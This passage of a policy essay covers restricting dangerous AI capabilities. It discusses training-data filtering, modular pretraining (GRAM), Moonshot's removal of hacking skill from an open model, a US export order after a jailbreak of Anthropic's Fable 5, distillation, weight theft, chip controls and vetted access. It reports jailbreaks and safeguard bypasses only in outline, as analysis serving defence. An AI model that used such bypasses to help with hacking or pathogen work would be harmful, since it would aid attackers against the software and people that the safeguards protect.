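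These results are impressive, but the retraining took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips and used roughly one token for every 1,800 in the original training. A well-funded group could do far more. An attacker could therefore still teach a filtered model about biological threats, but would have to supply the hazardous text and pay for the training instead of simply reviving knowledge the model already had. This supports the proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues to restrict new biological data.

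The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, and on school and college biology. But the researchers left virology and medical genomics out of the biology test because these subjects overlap too much with the hazardous material. So the damage didn't spread to other subjects, but the tests give little indication of how much useful virology the models lost. Someone developing a vaccine would probably find a filtered model much less helpful.

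A filtered model can also still use hazardous text that someone gives it. The researchers prepared 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, designed to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstracts, but none of the defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text.

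O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model that only looks things up gives an attacker little help, because the attacker could use the same search tool directly. This seems right for questions a layperson could answer from a paper's abstract. The argument may not hold for a stronger model that can combine fifty papers and explain to a novice where they disagree.

The researchers also taught the models false information about biological threats, hoping this would be a better safeguard than ignorance. It wasn't, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better on the tests.

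By August 2025, several leading developers had also said that they filtered harmful content from their training data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. A regulator can't give a model credit for filtering without those details.

### GRAM: putting the knowledge in a removable part

With filtering, a developer that wanted one version without virology for the public and another with it for vetted laboratories would have to train two models, which is extremely expensive at the scale of leading systems. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get both versions from a single training run. The team, mostly from the software company AE Studio, collaborated with Anthropic.

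Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), builds on earlier attempts to store different subjects in different parts of a model. DEMix, a 2022 design by Gururangan and others, gave each subject its own weights but had no shared core, so each set had to learn basic language again from limited data. In 2024 Cloud and others introduced gradient routing, which controls which weights may learn from which text. GRAM combines these ideas in a model with a large shared core and a small module for each dangerous subject.

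GRAM adds the modules to every layer of the network. In the main experiment, there were four subjects, and the relevant part of each layer produced

output = core + a × virology + b × cybersecurity + c × nuclear physics + d × specialised code

where each letter is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

The label on a piece of training text determines which weights learn from it. When the model processes a virology paper, the general weights and the virology module predict the next word together. The module always learns from the result, but the general weights learn from it only half the time. On general text, the general weights always learn, and one time in five the researchers also switch on a random module so that the general weights learn to work with or without one. Knowledge of virology therefore builds up mainly in the virology module, and the developer can remove most of it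 by deleting the module. Letting the general weights learn more often from virology papers makes the full model better at virology but leaves more of that knowledge behind after the deletion.

To measure how much a deletion removes, Roland and colleagues compare the result with an ordinary model trained on all the data. They find the point in the ordinary model's training at which it was equally good at predicting text on the subject:

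compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to do equally well ÷ its full training

Suppose the ordinary model trained for 100,000 steps, and the model without its virology module predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did after 50,000. The compute ratio is then 0.5. Ideally, the ratio would be 1 for every subject the developer keeps and 0 for every subject they remove.

In practice, the compute ratio stays well above 0 for removed subjects, because general text also teaches a model things that help it predict specialised text. In a small experiment, researchers sorted two million children's stories into 48 topics and gave four of the topics modules. With the module for alien encounters on, the compute ratio for those stories was 0.99. For stories about a deadline or time limit, a removed topic, it was 0.61. A model that had never seen such stories scored 0.65, so GRAM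 removed at least as much as filtering did. But a model can evidently learn most of what it needs to predict a story about a deadline from stories about other things.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of the four subjects. For specialised code, they used Lisp, an uncommon programming language. They compared GRAM with filtering, MaxEnt and adapters. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that a developer trains on top of a filtered model, one set for each subject.

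| Method | Training for five versions of the model | After retraining on 0.5 million tokens | Compute ratio on removed subjects with half the data unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Five full runs | Most of the removal lasted | 0.85 |
| Adapters on a filtered model | About one run | Most of the removal lasted | 0.85 |
| GRAM | About one run | Most of the removal lasted | 0.60 |
| Unlearning with MaxEnt | About one run | Most of the knowledge returned | Not compared |

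The retraining in this experiment was about 600 times smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues say that it represents a limited attacker, and that even filtered models would likely recover some of the dangerous knowledge with much more data or computing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GRAM lasts longer than unlearning, but it doesn't show that either GRAM or filtering would stop a determined group.

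GRAM's clearest advantage is with unlabelled data, which matters because nobody can correctly label every document on the internet. A filter treats an unlabelled virology paper as general text, so the whole model learns from it. GRAM keeps every module on for unlabelled text. The researchers think that once labelled papers have made the virology module specialise, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled papers, so deleting the module removes that knowledge too. But they chose which labels to remove at random, whereas a real labelling system would be more likely to miss particular kinds of document, such as those in other languages or with unfamiliar terms. Roland and colleagues list this as an open problem in a blog post about their work.

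Developers can also turn on any combination of modules. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 configurations from one training run, whereas filtering would need 16 runs. With all four modules on, the model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, even though it had never trained with all four on together. Adapters, by contrast, interfered with one another when the researchers combined them.

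The researchers also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subjects, and the less it recovered when retrained. They tentatively suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which help with every subject, while larger models learn more that is specific to virology, which they can't get from other text. The trend is encouraging, but at the two largest sizes they trained only one model with each method.

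GRAM would suit tiered openness well, because a developer could publish the core and keep the modules for vetted users. But the modules would be a new target for theft. In the 800-million-parameter model, each module has 49 million parameters, or about 100 megabytes in a common format. If one leaked, anyone who had downloaded the core could add it to their copy.

The divisions between modules are also coarse. The nuclear physics module learned from published papers, many from the US Department of Energy's research archive, so deleting it removes much of the nuclear knowledge that governments have left open. To follow the nuclear precedent more closely, a developer would need a module for weapon design alone, and only people who know the secrets could reliably label its training text.

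Anthropic calls the work preliminary. It has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. The experiments measured how well models predict text, not how well they perform tasks. The researchers also don't know whether the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions, would strengthen or weaken the separation.

### Facts and skills

The biggest obstacle to both methods is entanglement, the overlap between a dangerous ability and useful ones. Roland and colleagues accept that if the overlap is large enough, no method may be able to separate them. How serious the problem is depends on what the developer wants to remove.

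Rare facts are the easiest knowledge to remove from a model. One sample question in WMDP-Bio is about which mutations repeatedly appeared when H5N1 flu spread through the air between mammals, the kind of finding that US officials tried to keep out of journals in 2011. General knowledge of biology isn't enough to answer it, because scientists had to infect ferrets to find out. Few documents contain the answer, and a model trained on none of them probably won't know it.

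Habits of behaviour are much harder to filter out than precise knowledge. Two teams discussed by O'Brien and colleagues removed toxic and harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. They suspected that a model needs some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to tendencies that don't depend on precise knowledge, such as rudeness or obeying harmful requests. They expect filtering to work for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents.

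Hacking fits neither description well. Finding a flaw in a program mostly means reading the code closely and working out how it handles input its author didn't expect. Programmers use the same skill to fix their own mistakes. An attacker may not need many rare facts, because the program itself contains much of the necessary information. This resembles the test in which O'Brien and colleagues gave their models the abstracts, where filtering didn't help.

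GRAM's cybersecurity module doesn't settle whether dangerous knowledge can be taken out of a general model. The module was trained on academic papers, and the evaluation measured how well the model predicted such papers without the module. A model could become worse at predicting papers on computer security and still be good at breaking into computers.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

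Moonshot provided more direct evidence in October 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to its open-weight model Kimi K3. According to Maier's summary (2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), the company reported that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the later stages of training were increased. Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It said it removed both for the public version and kept the general programming tasks.

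Moonshot then measured the effect with an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the program's source code, a short hint and three attempts to produce a working attack. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) gives these results.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
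| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the security material | 90.5% |

With the security material, the new model solved 57 percentage points more of the tasks than Kimi K3. Without it, the gain was still 48 points. Kimi K3 was already a capable starting point. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June.

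The removal looks more effective if one counts failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. The unfiltered version also scored close to the maximum, so a harder test might have shown a bigger difference. But an attacker can try many targets, and a model that succeeds against four in five is nearly as useful as one that succeeds against nine in ten.

This was not a clean test of filtering, though. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so it inherited whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security. Moonshot removed material only from later stages. A model filtered from the beginning, like those in *Deep Ignorance*, might be considerably worse at hacking. Maier concludes that hacking ability emerges from general training data. That is probably largely true, but the experiment can't show how much of the remaining 81% came from general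 programming skill and how much from security knowledge Kimi K3 already had.

According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot aimed only to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own figures it succeeded, since the released model scored below DeepSeek's open model and the unfiltered version would have scored above it. Moonshot also says that the released model is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is a reasonable use of marginal risk, but small increases add up. Moonshot's open models went from solving a third of these cyber tasks to four fifths within months, and the company could still say that it had not extended the frontier.

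Independent testing also suggests that the released model is good at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new practice networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest network. In July, the institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, and it now thinks the gap has broadly held. If Moonshot's removal had made a large difference, one might have expected the gap to widen.

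Moonshot could have removed more, but taking out more code and debugging would probably have made the model worse at programming, one of its main uses. The released version came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. A company competing at that level has little reason to give up programming ability to make a free model safer.

The third premise, that developers can separate the dangerous part of AI from the rest, therefore looks mostly right for specialised facts about pathogens and mostly wrong for hacking. This still helps the case for tiered openness, because filtering works best against biological threats, which defenders need the longest to prepare for. For hacking, a delay before release may give defenders enough time.

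### Working out what was withheld

A model that reasons well might reconstruct knowledge that its developer left out, much as the Nth Country physicists and Howard Morland reconstructed nuclear secrets. A model trained on all the open physics literature but nothing about weapons would start from a position similar to theirs, and it could work much faster.

Neither *Deep Ignorance* nor the GRAM experiments tested this. O'Brien and colleagues used small models that answered single questions and weren't trained to follow instructions or reason at length. The nearest evidence is a caveat in the blog post by Roland and colleagues. Larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects, but they were still better at those subjects than smaller models. An attacker cares about the absolute level of ability. If that keeps rising as models grow, a large filtered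 model could eventually know more about a forbidden subject than today's small unfiltered ones.

How far reasoning can replace the missing data probably depends on how easily a model can check its guesses. A model can check for a possible flaw in a program by running it, and can try again within seconds if the guess was wrong. This is another reason to expect hacking ability to survive the removal of security material. In biology, a model might suggest a hundred mutations that could make a virus spread more easily, but even a very capable model would need laboratory experiments to learn which of them work. Nuclear weapon design is somewhere in between, since physicists can calculate a great deal but can't be sure of a new design without testing it.

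Filtering should therefore stay effective longest for knowledge that comes from slow, expensive experiments. Even then, a developer shouldn't rely on a test of short factual questions, because a filtered model might fail it and still find the answers with more time and access to reference material. A better test would give the filtered model hours to reason, the published literature and the tools an attacker would have, then compare it with an unfiltered model under the same conditions.

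## Enforcing restrictions on models

The fourth premise requires restrictions that work in practice as well as in court. The US government has tried one large restriction on access to models so far. In June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models. Anthropic obeyed within hours, which was possible only because both models were closed.

### The order of 12 June

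On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for people who defend important software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

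On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, and that he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

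The two sides disagreed about how serious the Amazon finding was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read code and fix its flaws (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Anthropic later tested weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that many could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

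Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. If the tests were sound, the order removed almost no risk, because anyone who wanted this help could get it from another model.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department relied on export law. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company an "is informed" letter, privately notifying it that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without the public comment that usually precedes a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but a letter covering every foreigner was unprecedented.

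Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One covers military-intelligence users from specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, so it is an odd basis for excluding Canadians. The other lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power.

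The department also needed to show that Anthropic was exporting something. A user of a hosted model types a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control.

| What counts as the export | Whom a control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who handle them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
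| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive such answers | The letter named whole models, not kinds of answer |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Officials have not usually treated remote use of software as an export |

The department's earlier opinions are the main obstacle to the broadest reading. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, cites three, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which concluded that remote access to software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. This suggests that BIS did not already have that authority.

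Harvard Law Review argues that access to a model probably isn't a controlled release of its technology, even though a rival can train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. The government could argue that distillation gives away some of the technology, but the same reasoning would apply to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Export rules let companies release object code to foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

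The argument about dangerous answers is stronger, since the rules may cover a working attack program itself. But that would justify blocking the whole model, rather than just those answers, only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, and whether they worked was in dispute. The rules also fit this task badly. Another Just Security article describes them as designed for separate transfers of fixed information between known parties, whereas a model produces new answers on demand for users who may be anonymous.

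On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department withdrew it a week later but reserved the right to impose it again, so companies still can't be sure whether their foreign users need a licence.

### Trusted partners and a negotiated end

The department first relaxed the order on 26 June, when a second letter from Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the partners were more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick didn't mention Fable 5, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, though officials knew who the partners were.

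Two weeks is quick for a system of vetted access. Anthropic already had Project Glasswing, which probably helped, whereas the biosecurity board that considered the bird-flu papers in 2012 had no ready way to send the withheld details to the right people.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the rest of the order. He cited a new evaluation of the risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to screen requests. It blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing for joint research. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that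 Lutnick could restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

The order therefore ended in a bargain, without a public standard for how resistant to jailbreaks a model must be. It was an effective display of power, because a company with American offices and customers can't safely ignore such a letter, even if lawyers doubt that it is valid. But officials who wanted to stop a few foreign intelligence services ended up cutting off every user, including American defenders and possibly some of the foreign researchers who could have helped with the repair.

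*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an opinion article, argues that the reversal proves such a restriction is hard to sustain while similar capabilities are available elsewhere. That may not be the full explanation, because Anthropic's concessions also gave officials much of what they wanted. Still, the availability of other models did weaken the restriction. In the same month, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model at hacking. A commentary in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that the United States can stay ahead by denying rivals its best models.

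### Published weights are outside export law

American export rules don't cover software or technology that its owner has published. The exemption reflects the value American law places on free access to information. But it also means that an AI developer can avoid a control by posting a model for the whole world, even though the control would apply if the developer sent the same file privately to one foreign customer.

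The Biden administration kept this exemption when it issued the first export controls on model weights in January 2025. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* adds that companies could not send such weights to countries under an arms embargo, including China and Russia. Elsewhere, only companies based in a favoured group of countries could store the weights, and only in data centres that met strict security standards.

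To avoid restricting closed models that were no better than a free one, officials exempted any closed model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best published model. As National Law Review notes, this meant the threshold rose as developers published better models. A company could also train an open-weight model further and export the result privately without a licence, as long as the extra training took no more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, about 70% of the computing needed to train the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example.

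The floating threshold put marginal risk into law, but it also let a single foreign developer cancel an American control by publishing a strong model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that the exemption left the rule covering only a narrow class of models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule as a burden on innovation, so nobody found out how well it would have worked.

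Congress could try to end the exemption for weights, although courts might object on free-speech grounds. The change would help only with weights that have not yet been published, because after publication an American licence requirement would mostly bind Americans.

### Foreign models are a few months behind

How long one country's restriction stays useful depends on how soon someone elsewhere publishes an equally capable model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated this delay for hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those a technically minded beginner could solve to those for experts with more than ten years' experience. It also tested them on a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

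AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The table compares these results with later ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
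|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index | The best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI's newer, better-defended networks | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

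AISI's July figures may slightly understate what open models can do, because the testers made no special effort to improve the models' performance. But the network in that test had no active defenders, and the institute considered its network results weaker evidence than its results on the short tasks. It also warned against applying the lag to other subjects, such as biology.

The gap can look wider on very difficult work. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs from web pages. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it failed at the hardest levels of attack and fell far behind the leading American models, though it beat GLM-5.2. Its successor matched Mythos 5 on AISI's newer networks within months, so a large gap in one test may not last long.

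Price doesn't deter attackers either. A full attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack on the newer networks cost about $42 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of the tasks.

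American export controls can't do much about the weights of Chinese models, since the files aren't American exports. The government can put a foreign company on the Entity List, which stops American firms from selling it controlled goods without a licence. This might slow the company's next model, but people would keep the copies they had already downloaded of its last one. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Washington seemed certain to list some Chinese technology companies.

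Uren also reported that Beijing was apparently considering its own export restrictions, which could cover open-weight models. Restricting those models would lengthen the lag far more than anything the United States could do alone, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. China had not blocked such releases by November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The United States could restrict its own open-weight developers, but they don't make the most capable open-weight models. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China and would push universities, startups and governments elsewhere towards Chinese models. This seems right as long as Chinese developers keep releasing open-weight models. The objection would be much weaker if both countries agreed to hold back the same capabilities.

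### Copying a model through its answers

Keeping weights private doesn't stop distillation. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, September 2026).

Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026). Distillation is common, as they said, and isn't illegal in itself, but the terms of service of OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using it to build a competitor.

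Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither side is neutral, since American officials want grounds for restrictions and Chinese companies want credit for their engineering.

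The disagreement matters because the right remedy depends on the cause. If distillation is the main cause, American companies could lengthen the lag by checking who their customers are and limiting bulk queries. If it is one cause among several, the same measures would inconvenience customers and add perhaps a few weeks to the lag.

The hacking results fit either view. Moonshot could hardly have distilled Mythos 5 directly, because Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, yet Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with it in about five months. But Fable 5 has the same underlying model and is available to the public. Its filters block dangerous hacking requests but allow most ordinary programming, a skill that carries over to finding flaws. A rival could therefore learn some of the hacking ability from Fable 5 without asking it about hacking.

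The Decoder suggests in a headline that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's weakness at building attacks. This is plausible, since a closed model that refuses to write attacks gives a copier few examples to learn from. If so, filters may delay the most specialised skills while general ones spread. Nuclear power has no real equivalent to distillation, because buying electricity from a reactor doesn't help anyone build one.

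### Theft

A thief who steals the weights gets everything at once, including whatever the developer's filters were hiding. The file is large but not unmanageably so. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up

4 × 10¹¹ × 2 = 8 × 10¹¹ bytes,

or 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An ordinary one-gigabit connection could send it in under two hours.

Inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing what remains, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer has to detect the copying itself. Companies can reduce the risk of theft by storing the weights in few places, giving few employees access to them and capping how much data can leave the machines. These precautions become harder to maintain as more data centres host the model.

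Stolen weights are also more immediately useful than the documents Soviet spies took from the Manhattan Project, because a thief needs only suitable chips and mostly public software to run them.

Export law applies most clearly to model weights. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself", so giving them to a foreigner probably counts as an export even if typing a question into the model does not. But licensing every foreign employee who works with weights would burden American laboratories, which depend on foreign researchers, and it would not stop a citizen from selling the weights.

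Theft can be less damaging than publication because a foreign state that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret, and may use it for spying without giving it to criminals. A restriction aimed at terrorists or extortion gangs could therefore still work after a foreign intelligence service steals the model. But the theft is a serious failure if the restriction was meant to exclude that state, as the June order was.

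### Chips, training runs and hosting services

If Khawam is right that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, the best chokepoint is the supply of advanced chips. Comparing chips to fissile material is useful, but the comparison fails in several respects.

| | Fissile material | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Radiation helps inspectors identify and measure it, though shielding can hide small amounts | A few are easy to hide, but a site with 100,000 is not |
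| Shelf life | Thousands of years or more | A few years at the front of the field |
| Substitutes | Almost none for a nuclear bomb | More of an older chip, a home-made chip, a rented chip or a better training method |
| After use | The bomb uses it up | The same chips can train another model |

A training run on 100,000 chips draws at least 100 megawatts, at a kilowatt or more per chip. A government can find a site of that size from its power supply and cooling equipment. But a finished model needs far fewer chips to run, as an attack that cost $42 shows. Chip controls can therefore slow the development of new models but do very little to limit the use of existing ones.

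Smuggled chips soon fall behind the newest ones, so failing to stop them matters less in the long run than losing a kilogram of plutonium, which stays dangerous indefinitely. But the computing needed for any given capability also falls, by about tenfold a year on Anson Ho's best guess. At that rate, 1,000 smuggled chips could do next year what would take 10,000 of them today. So even as the chips become less useful for competing with the leaders, they become more useful for reaching a particular dangerous capability.

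China is working on substitutes but doesn't yet have all of them. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) reports that China's new immersion lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, are not ready for production. It argues that American and allied companies are speeding up China's progress by continuing to service equipment, and that existing US rules offer a response. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that chip controls can delay China's progress but can't secure a lasting American lead.

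Renting chips is a simpler way around the controls. A company that can't import an advanced chip may be able to rent time on one in another country, because export law has traditionally covered the shipment of goods, not their remote use. The same gap made the June order doubtful. The Remote Access Security Act would close it by giving BIS power over remote access to controlled items. The Act would probably help chip controls more than chatbot controls, since a rented cluster has few customers and each one needs a lot of computing.

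Within a single country, restrictions are most practical to enforce on large training runs, which have known owners and last long enough for officials to ask for tests before release. Officials can't rely on this approach for small runs or later fine-tuning, and they have no authority over runs abroad. For such restrictions to work, the main AI powers would need to agree on them, or at least restrict the same few capabilities.

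Many people who use open-weight models don't have the machines to run the largest ones, so they pay a hosting service to do it. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese companies give the weights away and sell the services around them, which makes other countries dependent.

A rule could require every host, whatever model it runs, to keep records and block the most dangerous requests. This would restore some of the control lost when a model is published, at least over customers who use a host for convenience. It would not stop a criminal group with its own chips or a host in a country that ignores the rule. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* similarly opposes a ban on open models but would require their developers to reduce foreseeable risks. For hacking, reducing risks is a more realistic aim than keeping the capability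 secret.

### What a delay of some months is worth

The best evidence that a short delay can help comes from Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model that the company gave only to Project Glasswing's partners in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the partners used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Within about five months, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that could also build complete attacks on its own. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests.

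Fasano and colleagues work for a competitor of Z.ai, and the number of flaws found doesn't show how many the partners had repaired by then. Still, finding the flaws was a much better result than secrecy alone could have achieved, because the partners needed the restricted model to find them. The benefit depended on giving the partners the model while withholding it from others.

Security fixes take time to reach users, and attackers can learn from them. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet sent to users. The model worked out what each fix was for and built attacks on six recent versions of the browser. It needed only $1,000 of computing to produce an attack that could steal files and passwords from someone who just opened a web page. Mozilla is a fast and competent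 developer, so slower ones are probably more exposed.

A delay therefore most helps organisations that have the restricted model, control their own software and can send repairs to users automatically. Browser makers and large online services come closest to meeting these conditions. A hospital with old equipment gains much less, because it may still be waiting for a repair when the open model is released. It might benefit more from a few months' notice in which to disconnect vulnerable machines than from a long list of flaws.

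Each new closed model can also renew the defenders' lead. If open models stay five months behind, defenders with the newest closed model will always have had five months to look for the flaws that the next open one can find. This is a reason to restrict hacking ability even though each restriction soon expires. It depends on the gap holding and on defenders getting early access without interruption. The June order interrupted that access by taking Mythos 5 away from American defenders for two weeks, about a tenth of a five-month lead.

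The same five months would help far less against biological weapons, because defences can take years to build. Restrictions on a model that could help design a pathogen would have to last much longer, which makes foreign developers' cooperation essential. Until governments have that cooperation, keeping hazardous data out of training is likely to protect people for longer than trying to contain a model already trained on it.

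## Who gets the restricted capabilities, and who goes without

A delay of several months protects people only if defenders can use the restricted model in the meantime, so someone has to choose the defenders. In 2026, AI companies mostly made that choice, although the US government briefly overruled one of them in June. Restriction also shuts out some people who would have used the model well.

### How vetted access works

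Anthropic started with a short list, giving Claude Mythos Preview only to its Project Glasswing partners. OpenAI instead set up a programme that people could apply to join. It announced a pilot in February in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and by April was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to checking who uses them.

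The levels below come from OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).

| Who | What OpenAI checks | What they can use |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | No special checks | General models with safeguards against hacking requests |
| Verified defenders | Identity, by an automated process for individuals | The same models with fewer refusals on security work |
| Selected security companies, organisations and researchers | Further evidence that they are genuine defenders | GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version fine-tuned for security work |

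GPT-5.4-Cyber can examine a compiled program for malware or weaknesses without the source code. This helps defenders inspect software they didn't write, but it would help attackers do the same.

OpenAI announced a similar arrangement for biology in August 2025, offering a less restricted GPT-5 to vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences. Vetting is harder in biology than in security. A security company can point to the systems it protects, but a virologist studying how a virus spreads may ask the same questions as someone who wants to spread one. A good reputation doesn't guarantee that a customer is safe, either. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

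OpenAI says it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", but the company writes the criteria and runs the checks. It may also limit access for customers who don't want it to keep any of their data, or who reach its models through another company's platform. A genuine defender, such as a hospital with strict privacy rules, could therefore fail to qualify for the best tools.

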